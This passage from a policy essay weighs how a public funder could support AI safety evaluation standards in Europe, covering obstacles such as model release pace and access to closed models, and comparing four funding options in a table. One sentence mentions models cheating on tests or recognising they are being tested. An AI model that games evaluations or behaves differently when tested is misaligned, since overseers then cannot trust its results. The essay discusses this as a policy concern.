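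The advice probably applies to catastrophic risk too, but for somewhat different reasons. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help build a biological weapon, so the dispute over values may be narrower than it is for fairness. But the science is harder to share. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the safety institutes' network have not settled how much evaluators should reveal about their methods when doing so could help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

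### Four obstacles and the best replies

Research projects and standards committees work more slowly than companies release new models. Several generations of models can come out during a three-year grant, and a European standard takes even longer. Even full-time testers struggle to keep up, and some told Axios that companies were giving them far less time to test models before release.

But good testing practice changes more slowly than models do. The advice to keep final questions separate from practice questions will still be sound for the next generation of models. The safety institutes discussed their areas of agreement in San Diego in 2025 and published their guidance the following July. Individual questions become outdated much faster, because models may see them in training or start answering nearly all of them correctly. A research project should therefore develop both a first set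 of questions and a way to keep producing new ones.

Consortia often lack access to the strongest models and the computing power to test them. Even the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access and relies on companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Still, the institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, so a public body can get access.

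A consortium could develop its method on open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine from the inside, and ask such an institute to try it on closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, which is a short delay for a research project. Computing costs remain a problem, and the safety institutes have not agreed whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good enough.

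Companies outside Europe hold most of the evidence. None of the 12 companies on METR's list has its headquarters in the EU, and OpenAI wants the United States to lead on international standards. European researchers could again end up responding to texts that others have drafted, as JTC 21 did with ISO/IEC 42001.

However, companies that offer their models in the EU have to answer to the AI Office, which can request information and run its own tests. Researchers can also use what companies publish. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. The team included James Gealy of SaferAI, who edits SC 42's text on testing generative AI, and Enrico Panai, who has won several StandICT.eu fellowships, so its findings have an obvious route into the committees. But only internal records show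 whether companies do what their published frameworks promise. The AI Office would have to share some of its evidence with researchers, under rules that keep trade secrets and dangerous details confidential.

A standard written too early can entrench ineffective policies, while delay leaves people exposed. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". The safety institutes add that automated marking tends to favour what a computer can easily score. If a standard required a multiple-choice biology test, companies would have a reason to improve their models' scores on it, even if the real danger came from a model guiding someone through laboratory work.

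The best approach is to standardise what companies must measure and disclose, and to put the tests themselves in a shorter document with an expiry date. This fits Lewis and colleagues' argument that the AI Act should at first serve as a framework for learning which measures work. Waiting to set standards can lock in weak practice, because companies are already choosing their own thresholds and will be reluctant to tighten them later.

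### Four ways to spend the money

The table compares four ways a public funder could support safety standards. Each would require grant terms that ordinary research grants often leave out.

| Option | Who decides what counts as safe | What the grant should require |
|---|---|---|
| Public test methods and reference data | Each company, unless a regulator sets a limit | Trials in at least two independent laboratories, and paid maintenance after the project |
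| CWAs revised often | The workshop's participants | Money for revisions, paid places for people with no commercial interest, and a public record of proposals |
| Process standards that leave thresholds to regulators | The regulator, or each company if the regulator sets none | Paid committee time until the final vote, and evidence that could support a threshold |
| Codes later turned into standards | The code's drafters and the companies first, then the national standards bodies | Access to evidence of how companies apply the code, and the right to publish findings |

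Public test methods have the best precedent. The AI Security Institute has released a guide to its evaluation tools, with open-source code that other organisations can adopt. Philanthropists paid for RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, which is written partly for companies that must evaluate their models under the AI Act. A public grant could fund similar work and the large question sets that go with it. The funder would also have to pay someone to keep the final questions secret, because developers could otherwise train on them, deliberately or by accident.

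A consortium could in theory publish a CWA and revise it once or twice during a three-year grant. That is fast enough to respond to new findings about models cheating on tests or recognizing that they are being tested. But if most participants work for developers, the companies will effectively set their own limit, and if no developers take part, they may ignore the result.

Leading developers already accept process standards to some extent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework inform its approach. A process standard can require a company to test for certain dangers, record the uncertainty and act when a result crosses a threshold. A regulator can set that threshold and change it as evidence improves. The risk is that the regulator never sets one, which would leave the decision to the company, as JTC 21's draft on risk management does.

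Turning codes into standards would let drafters learn from several years of use. The UK is considering a similar path. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work with companies on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", without seeking to make them mandatory. But companies would have years to get used to a weak commitment before anyone tried to strengthen it. A funder could reduce this risk by paying independent researchers to compare how companies apply the same commitment.

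Combining public test methods with process standards seems most promising, because it separates the scientific work from the decision about risk. In the hacking example, researchers would supply the 500 tasks and measure how much results vary between laboratories. The standards committee would set the number of attempts and the contents of the report. The AI Office would decide whether extra safeguards should begin at 40% or 20%, although EU legislators might first have to give it the power to impose a binding limit.
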